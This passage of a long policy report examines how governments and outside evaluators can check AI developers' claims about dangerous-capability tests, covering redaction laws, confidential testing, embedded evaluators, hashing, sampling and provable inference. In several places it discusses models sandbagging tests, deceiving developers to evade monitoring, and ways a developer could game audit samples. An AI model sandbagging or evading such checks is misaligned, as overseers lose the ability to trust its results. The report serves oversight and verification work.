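A developer that keeps evidence out of a public report can still show it to a government in confidence. Officials could then check a claim that an agent lacks some ability without helping rivals or criminals. But most existing rules require developers to hand over only summaries, and Britain has no such rules. In late 2026, a committee of British MPs asked for more.

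### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

METR's November 2026 report on how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic left out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete version. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne gave the company until 4 December to send it or explain each redaction.

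On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to send either the full report or the omitted parts. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other AI developers. White gave this reason for all the redactions together, but accepted that they make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

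Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing the material, but said the company could still show it privately to a committee that has to scrutinise AI developers. Anthropic had not publicly answered by 5 December.

Byrne is right that the two kinds of disclosure are different. The redacted information can help only a rival that gets hold of it, so White's reason justifies withholding it from MPs only if they might leak or publish it. MPs could do so, since in 2018 another Commons committee published about 250 pages of internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. White doesn't mention this risk in the letter, though it would have been a better answer to Byrne than commercial sensitivity alone.

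### California's rules on redaction

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets disclosure rules for developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. When these developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can do this in a system card.

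Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't require it to say whether its conclusions depend on what it removed, or to show anyone the full version, though the state's Attorney General could presumably demand that version in a lawsuit.

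Developers may not always know how much they're allowed to redact. Martinez (2025) considers a developer that holds another company's confidential information. It may break a confidentiality agreement by redacting too little, or break the law by redacting too much. A developer that tests its model on an evaluator's private tasks could face this problem.

The bigger gap is that SB 53 requires only summaries. In the invented test of 60 hacking attempts, the developer could report that its model scored 10%, below the 25% mark, and leave out the 18 faulty exercises and 12 refusals. It wouldn't have to declare a redaction, because it had no duty to include the causes of failure. The five-year rule wouldn't cover the transcripts either, since it applies only to information that a developer redacts from a document.

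SB 53 could still cover the causes of failure indirectly, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer might be breaking this rule if it presented the 10% score as proof of inability while knowing that half of its attempts had tested nothing. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The Attorney General would also need some reason beyond the score itself to suspect that the score was misleading.

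Sandbagging, where a model fails a test on purpose, might be an exception. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The rule doesn't apply to evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, but an ordinary hacking test isn't designed to bring out deception, so a developer that caught its model sandbagging on one might have to report it. The state's form only has to cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The public would see only anonymised, combined information in an annual report, which the state must produce from 2027.

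### New York's shorter law

The original text of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to make unredacted documentation of their safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted summary of the audit.

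Those duties never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendments repealed and replaced the original article. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the new version brings the law into line with California's. The new version also drops the independent audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

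The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* has nearly the same wording on redactions as SB 53, including the permitted reasons, the duty to describe and justify each redaction, and the five-year rule. New York gives developers less time to report a critical safety incident (72 hours) but also exempts the reports from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes.

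New York could get more detail without passing another law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, as published by Public.Law, allows the state office in charge to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The office could use this power to ask for a count of failures by cause in every test that a developer cites as evidence that a model can't do something. A developer could compile the count from its own transcripts, and the office could read it in minutes.

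StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to bring auditors back through a second law, which would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would let more officials read the reports but wouldn't make the reports more detailed.

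### Europe asks for samples of the runs

Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. By the time signatories release a model in the code's most capable category, they must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on it, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise.

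The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's serious risks. It must also explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, how the developer elicited the model's best performance, and how the scores compare with people's, if that comparison is available. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which for an agent can be transcripts. The developer must also provide any other transcript that matters for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples.

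The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. So the AI Office may learn that an agent failed because of a broken tool, while the public reads only that the model fell below a threshold.

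Five samples are enough to reveal a common problem. If the developer in the invented test sent five of its 60 runs, chosen at random, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was a spurious failure and an 84% chance that at least one involved a faulty exercise. But five runs can't show how common these problems are, and they would probably miss a rare one. If the agent had cheated in three of the 60 runs, there would be a 23% chance that the sample included at least one of them. Officials who spot something odd would need to use their right to ask for more.

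Unlike the two American laws, the EU Code gives a regulator direct evidence about why agents fail. But it doesn't require developers to sort all their failures by cause, so the AI Office has to work out the causes from the samples or ask the developers.

### Testing agreements

Officials who test a model themselves have their own transcripts, so they don't have to rely on the developer's account of its failures. Britain's AISI, for example, had all 6,390 runs from its hacking study, while the public got excerpts and statistics. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release.

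These arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in the government and at AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic's reasons were unconfirmed and that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

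The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects reactions to Anthropic's decision. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. However, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so developers hadn't abandoned British testing altogether.

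Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already reached a conclusion close to Newton-Rex's before it asked Anthropic for METR's report. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, it warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a developer and the government disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in Britain's system, including the lack of legal powers to access models and of independent verification of safety claims.

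The British public can't easily follow which models the government tests. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December, a Foreign Office minister wrote that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", in an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The minister also wrote that AISI has a strong relationship with Anthropic, but didn't mention Mythos 5.1. Anyone who read only that answer would probably have assumed that AISI had tested Mythos 5.1.

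The public knows even less about some American arrangements. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework. If officials test models under unpublished rules, outsiders may not know what a developer had to show the officials, let alone what the officials saw.

American developers have also promised to use private auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some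 auditors may start work before they exist. Auditors could catch the faulty exercises in the invented test by reading transcripts of failed runs, but could miss them if they only checked that the developer followed its own procedures.

### A plan for confidential reports

A June 2024 proposal for "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities" would regularly give the US government evidence about AI abilities that could do serious harm but may also help defenders, such as finding security flaws. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing.

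Under the proposal, anyone who discovered such an ability would report it to a coordinating office, preferably inside the government. The office would judge how serious the report was and pass it to agencies and companies that could respond. In one example, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The government's cybersecurity agency confirms the result, and the agency and developer use the model to find and fix weaknesses before anyone else builds a similar model.

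Under the proposal, a report would list every dual-use test the developer had run on the model, with the results and the scope of the testing. It would also cover safeguards and the computing power used in training, but not the model's architecture, training data, or training and fine-tuning techniques. The proposal treats the omitted details as commercially sensitive and likely targets for theft, and says agencies shouldn't collect insights into how to achieve a capability.

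That exclusion would protect developers, but it would also make it harder to check their claims about what a model can't do. Suppose fine-tuning raises an agent's score from 3 of 20 tasks to 8 of 20. Officials could learn both scores but not how the developer did the fine-tuning, so they couldn't judge whether a better method would have raised the score further. A detailed account of why the agent failed the other 12 tasks might also be excluded if it included information on how to fix the failures. The proposal aims to warn the government about what models can do, which requires less detail than checking claims about what they can't do.

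Under the proposal, Congress would make reporting mandatory for leading developers. At the time, an executive order from President Biden already required them to report some test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Is it enough for officials to see the evidence?

Developers worry that governments will leak what they learn. An agency that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for spies, and people move between governments and developers. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, questioned the government about Matt Clifford, who had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the government research agency ARIA. She asked what prevented the sharing, "intentional or otherwise", of commercially valuable information that ARIA had obtained.

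California deals with this risk partly by letting only staff with a specific need see reports on internal use. Governments could also ask for less sensitive evidence, such as a count of failures by cause, and collect transcripts of working exploits in bulk only when they have a good reason.

Governments may also lack the staff to make sense of what they receive. The 2024 proposal budgeted about $8 million a year for a coordinating office with 15 staff, who would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, each would get less than four working days of one person's time. METR's team spent about 140 working days at Anthropic on one much harder question. If Anthropic sent Byrne's committee the full report, the committee would need experts to help interpret it.

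Dependence on goodwill is harder to fix. An institute that criticises a developer may lose access to its next model, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, but a developer under a legal duty may hand over only the minimum. METR saw more of Anthropic's internal data under a voluntary agreement than California gets under SB 53. A government would probably do best to combine a legal minimum that includes evidence about causes, as the EU Code does for developers that sign it, with voluntary agreements for anything more.

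Even a well-staffed government with full access can misread the evidence, and a mandate like CAISI's can give it reasons to prefer one interpretation. AISI and CAISI can't check each other's results when a developer gives a model to only one of them, as may have happened with Mythos 5.1.

Byrne's committee argues that the government should decide which AI risks are acceptable and answer to Parliament for those decisions. MPs can't hold ministers to account if they, like the public, can't see the evidence. If AISI told ministers that a model was safe because its agents had failed every dangerous test, MPs would need to know at least how many of those failures were spurious to question that claim usefully.

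## Can outsiders check the evidence without receiving it?

An MP could find out how many of an agent's failures were spurious without getting a copy of every transcript. A trusted evaluator could read the transcripts inside the company and report the number, or a program could count the spurious failures on a computer that never releases the text. Cryptography can show that a developer hasn't altered its records since it announced them, or that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Evaluators already work inside companies, but nobody seems to have used the other methods on transcripts from a dangerous-capability evaluation.

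### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and announced in October that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

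In the invented test of 60 hacking attempts, an evaluator inside the company could read all 60 transcripts and then keep asking questions. The developer might have run 90 attempts and kept 60, or its engineers might have had a better scaffold that they didn't use. Readers can't tell from published transcripts whether either happened, but an evaluator might find out from the company's database of runs or by talking to an engineer. Evaluators inside the company can also see evidence that developers rarely publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to the raw reasoning of the most capable internal models at four companies, which is one of the best places to look for sandbagging.

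Evaluators with access also need the skill to use it well. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Solaiman also warned that a better scaffold could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator inside the company could test a model with the company's own scaffold, though METR's team didn't test Anthropic's unreleased models that autumn.

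The public still gets only what the evaluators write. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples in the Ukrainian-language news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. None of these obviously covers a transcript of a failed hacking test, but the full list may be longer.

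Anthropic requires its evaluators to have expertise, including in how evaluations go wrong, and to be independent, so they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR took no payment for its autumn work, but it relied on Anthropic for equipment, office space and free tokens.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

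The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's staff survey and its wording on acceleration, which partly answers the worry about independence. But readers can't know what other criticism METR might have made if it didn't need continued access. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer Gyges's objection about authority, but not the one about social ties.

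### Transcripts for approved readers

If a few evaluators are too small a group to trust, a developer could let more people read the transcripts under set conditions. Kirgis and colleagues recommend this kind of gated access, along with anonymising the transcripts, to address worries about contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They want it to be the default for the tests developers run before releasing a model.

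They don't set out a procedure, but one for the invented test might work like this. A researcher applies with a question, such as whether the 12 refusals were really refusals. The developer checks the researcher's identity and interests, removes the names of target systems and staff, and shows the transcripts in a viewer that doesn't allow downloads. The researcher labels the runs, the developer checks the text for secrets, and the researcher then publishes the counts.

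Gated access would let people with different definitions and suspicions examine the same runs. It would also let them check an AI judge properly. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to refine a judge's instructions on some transcripts, then compare its labels with a person's on other transcripts. An outsider can't do that from a table of results. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults. Approved readers could add their findings to it without releasing a transcript.

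No developer or evaluator seems to run a scheme like this for dangerous-capability tests. The nearest working example is METR's internal evaluation platform, which shows researchers only the transcripts from models they have permission to access. The software for limiting access therefore already exists, but developers and evaluators would still need a way to decide which outsiders to admit. A developer that decided alone could choose only outsiders who were friendly to it.

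Each new reader also adds some risk of a leak. If 20 approved researchers each had a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

### Running an analysis on transcripts nobody can copy

A stricter arrangement would let outsiders analyse transcripts without seeing them. The developer or institute would keep the transcripts on a closed server and run a researcher's program on every one. Staff would release only harmless results, such as counts. Health researchers already study some patient records in much the same way.

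Outside researchers could submit scanners like those analysts already write for Inspect Scout. Dubois and colleagues, for example, count an agent as refusing if it abandons a task with an excuse. A researcher who thought this definition too broad could write a narrower scanner, test it on public transcripts, and ask the AI Security Institute to run both versions on its 6,390 hacking runs. If the narrower scanner found half as many refusals, readers would know how much the count depended on the definition, and the institute would have released only the two counts.

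The researcher would have trouble telling whether the scanner worked, though. Kirgis and colleagues discovered their AI judges' mistakes on the airline benchmark only by checking every task by hand. The institute's staff could label a sample by hand for comparison, but the researcher would have to trust their labels. The institute would also have to limit the questions, because someone could slowly reconstruct a transcript by asking thousands of times whether it contains a particular phrase.

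Researchers would have to trust that the server ran their program unchanged, and the developer would have to trust that the program didn't copy anything. Special hardware can help with both. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described a set of tools called Confidential Inference, which keeps data encrypted except inside servers verified as trustworthy. In such systems, the chip typically measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a built-in key. The data's owner releases the decryption key only if the measurement matches an approved program.

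Anthropic is developing these tools to protect its customers' data and its models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), not to open up its evaluations. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that users of such hardware have to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. The method also requires particular chips. Even if these conditions were met, the hardware couldn't show that the developer had loaded every transcript, or that the transcripts were genuine.

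### Fixing the record with a hash

A developer can make later changes to its transcripts detectable by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically find a second file that matches. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents unless someone can guess them.

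Suppose a developer has 6,000 labelled transcripts. It puts each transcript in a file with its label and some random characters, and hashes the file. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it publishes. If an auditor later asks for transcript 4,112, the developer hands over that file and 13 of the intermediate hashes. The auditor recalculates the final hash from these and checks that it matches the published one, without seeing the other 5,999 transcripts.

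The random characters prevent guessing. If the developer hashed a short label such as "refusal" alone, anyone could hash the few likely labels and see which matched. Song uses the same kind of tree, also with random data in each entry, to lock in the record of a model's calculations.

A matching hash proves that the developer hasn't altered the file since publishing the hash. The file may still have been false from the start, because a faked transcript has as valid a hash as a true one. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, or faked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The developer could also have left out inconvenient runs before calculating the hash. Announcing the number of attempts in advance and publishing a hash as each one finishes could make such omissions harder, although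 the developer could still practise in private first.

### Reading 100 transcripts out of 6,000

Once the developer has published its hash, an auditor can check the labels by reading a random sample of 100 transcripts. If 3% of the 6,000 labels are wrong, the chance that all 100 in the sample are correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, that chance falls to 63%, and the auditor would need to read about 300 transcripts to get back to 95%.

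The auditor has to choose the sample after the developer publishes the hash, and in a way the developer can't predict. Some cryptographic schemes save time by calculating the sample from the hash. A dishonest developer could exploit this by changing a few of the random characters and recalculating the hash until the sample contains no errors. With 3% of the labels wrong, about one sample in 21 has none, so a computer would find one almost immediately. Song accounts for this kind of retrying, which is one reason the system in *FlashProve-Next* needs 315 samples by default.

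Finding an error may not tell an auditor whether the true score is under the developer's mark. Suppose the developer reports a success rate of 23%, just under its 25% mark, and the 3% of transcripts it mislabelled are all successes recorded as failures. The true rate is 26%. An auditor checking 100 transcripts would typically find about three errors, which the developer could dismiss as isolated slips. But three errors in 100 are compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the auditor couldn't confirm that the score was under the mark. A reported score of 10% would still be well under the mark even if the error rate were 8.5%.

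Even if every label is right, the developer's test may understate what the model can do. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a badly written search step made a model fail all 128 attempts at a question it could otherwise answer. An auditor could have read all 128 transcripts, correctly confirmed that each one was a failure, and still supported a false claim that the model couldn't answer the question.

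To check elicitation, an auditor needs access to the model to run it again with a better scaffold, more tokens or further training. A sample of transcripts can suggest what to try, such as more tokens if many runs end at the token limit.

### Proving which model answered

An auditor who reruns a test needs to know that the right model is answering. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator can't normally confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. A developer could also send an evaluator's requests to a weaker model, and not necessarily to cheat. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5, for example, switch some requests about AI development to an Opus model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as technically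 tractable with current methods. An auditor could use that proof to determine whether earlier test results still apply.

A signed receipt from the developer wouldn't help much because, as Song observes, it comes from the party whose cheating the auditor wants to detect. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) offers technical evidence that needs less computation. Its method makes a compact fingerprint of the values inside a model as it processes a text, which can reveal that someone has modified the model. But Song notes that checking such fingerprints requires the model's weights and the full text. The method therefore works for an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. For a closed model, it might work for an evaluator inside the company, but not for the public.

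A cryptographic proof lets outsiders check which model produced a response without having its weights. *Sable* (2026) compares such proofs with trusted hardware, fingerprints and having other people rerun the calculation. It finds that only a cryptographic proof can be checked by anyone, at any later time, on cryptographic assumptions alone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. The developer publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the model's weights, and produces a proof for each response that the committed model generated it. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without learning the weights.

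Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best such methods at thousands of times slower than ordinary use. The two comparisons used different systems, but the improvement is clearly large.

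FlashProve is still slow for agents. It handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. At that speed, a hacking run of 2.5 million tokens, the AI Security Institute's limit, would take more than six hours to prove, and the speed might not hold for such a long text. One GPU would need more than four years to prove 6,390 runs of that length, or about 26 days to prove a random sample of 100. A large developer could prove the sample in a few hours by using more GPUs.

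Outsiders also have to trust the proofs to some extent. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts only valid claims. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand.

Song, who has built a rival system, raises a problem with FlashProve that would matter more for long transcripts. FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which round differently. Over a long text, the two versions can start to produce different words, and an honest developer then can't prove what its model wrote. Song's system works with the model as companies run it, but checks only random parts of the calculation. At its default settings, a developer could skip just under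 half of the calculation in every response and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch wholesale substitutions, such as a smaller model, which make nearly every part wrong. Reducing the share a developer could skip from a half to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

For an agent's transcript, the larger gap is that a proof covers only what the model wrote. Song says that the system doesn't guarantee the truth of outputs from external tools. In the invented run with the sixty-second limit, a proof could show that the model concluded that the server had the security fix, but not that the earlier timeout happened. Song also excludes a model that strategically shortens its reasoning. If a model sandbagged by deliberately giving wrong answers, the proofs would still be valid.

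### The burden of keeping secrets

Evaluators who hold private transcripts have to protect them from theft and accidental disclosure. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer provides an unreleased model, staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can use the model or read its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that they can reveal a secret through the title of a calendar event, or by confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something.

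These precautions also limit what well-informed people can tell the public. METR's staff are asked not to say that every developer's models are far from being able to do a particular task, unless they are speaking officially for METR. They are among the few outsiders with the evidence to make that claim. A journalist who asks one of them informally should get an answer based only on public information.

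METR's defences have had two near misses. In an August 2026 security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key for using public models that March. A researcher had put an AI-written app online, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. The attackers asked an agent in the app for the key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice the extra usage sooner because it was accustomed to running huge evaluations. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, which limited the damage.

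In the second incident, in May, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer let outsiders reach unpublished evaluation data. The database should have held only material from public models, but someone had accidentally included some sensitive model data, a category that covers output from private models and hidden reasoning. Attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models were probing METR's systems at the time and tried this entry point in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent security researcher found it, and METR paid a bounty for the report. METR had earlier taken the viewer's query service offline during the wider attack, then restored it without noticing the bug.

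METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and paid for more outside testing. A university group that wanted to receive restricted transcripts might struggle to do the same. Developers could reduce the burden by keeping the transcripts on their own machines, as Anthropic can when METR's staff use Anthropic's laptops. A bug in METR's viewer couldn't then expose the transcripts, but METR would lose access to them if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

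## How should a report decide what to publish about a failure?

Few rules cover how much evaluators who hold private transcripts should say about a failure in their public reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. The standard, called STREAM, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers that follow it have to explain a low score in several ways, but they don't have to say why the model failed.

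### How STREAM works

The standard is based on a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, made for analysing developers' reports on weapons tests. The three lead authors each wrote an expanded version, combined their drafts and revised the result after hearing from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also scored two real reports with a near-final version, which helped the authors find wording that readers interpreted differently.

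STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. No single test has to meet all 28, because some criteria apply only to tests graded by people and others only to tests graded by a model.

| Group | Number of criteria | Example of what a report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The scores that would show that the model has or lacks the ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How often the graders agreed |
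| Elicitation | 3 | The prompts, tools and scaffold |
| Performance | 3 | The score and its margin of error |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The results that would have changed the conclusion |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer list of details. A report earns one point if it includes the minimum and most of the other details, half a point for the minimum alone, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it earns less than one point on any applicable criterion. They warn against using the points to judge whether a model is safe, because the points measure only the quality of the reporting, and a developer could score well by thoroughly describing a bad test.

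A developer doesn't lose points for leaving out hazardous or proprietary details if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute. The report has to disclose that it did so and include an attestation, the third party's statement about what it saw. For example, a developer might keep secret how it bypassed a model's refusals, but let the UK's AI Security Institute read the method and state whether the effort was serious. An attestation goes further than a redaction statement because someone outside the company vouches for the missing details.

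### Scores for real system cards

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports available in spring 2025, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

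A report that copied the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have overturned its conclusion. Readers need the last two to judge a low score.

The o3 report also shows that the choice of test can hide progress. On a virology test where the model picked one answer from a list, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later ran a harder version, in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

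Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed, so newer system cards may do better. Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest in October 2025. Nobody seems to have published a version for hacking or AI research since then, although McCaslin and colleagues thought writing one would be fairly simple. Some newer proposals cover other subjects. For instance, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard for the reports on internal use that developers write under the Californian and New York laws and the EU Code.

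### Low scores without causes

Suppose the developer in the invented test of 60 hacking attempts followed STREAM as if it covered hacking. Its report would have to include:

- whether it set the 25% mark before or after the test
- how it tried to get the model's best performance
- how many exercises the agent refused
- whether it got a higher score under any other conditions
- which results would have changed its conclusion

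Readers would therefore learn about the 12 refusals. They might not learn about the 18 attempts that faulty exercises spoiled, because STREAM covers quality checks on the grading materials but not how many attempts a fault affected. They would not learn why the agent failed the other 24.

No STREAM criterion requires a transcript of a failed run. STREAM requires one sample question and answer, and its template has a space for a "high-scoring" answer. It mentions spurious failures only in an example of good reporting, where an imaginary developer looks for them in transcripts before improving its prompts. A report could therefore get full marks without explaining any failures. This matters less for the question-and-answer tests that STREAM mostly addresses, since a wrong multiple-choice answer has fewer possible causes than a failed run of a thousand steps.

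One criterion comes close to addressing why agents fail. It requires a prediction of how much the model's performance might rise over the next three to six months with better elicitation. Evaluators could hardly make that prediction well without knowing why the model fails now.

Another proposal, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the people doing the testing, including who paid them and how much access they had. These are the details that reports most often leave out. Twenty existing reports, each scored from 0 to 2, averaged 0.35 for describing access and 0.15 for describing how the auditors were chosen and paid. Audit cards also include a test's limitations, which could cover broken tasks, but none of their six main features is an account of failures.

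The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Under this advice, an evaluator who found and fixed a cause of failure would record both the cause and the fix. The network, whose members are nine countries and the EU, intends the advice mainly for simpler tests than agent evaluations. For agents, it refers evaluators to other guidance, including the draft guidelines that accompany CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a community project that collects test results, encourages developers to disclose which version of a scaffold they used and how it handles the model's context.

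Publishing every detail of why an agent failed would sometimes give readers instructions for building a better agent. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government, recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer. It recommends openness by default, except for dangerous datasets, attack methods and test questions that could leak into training data. A fix that makes an agent more capable doesn't fit neatly into any of those exceptions.

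### An agent that forgets

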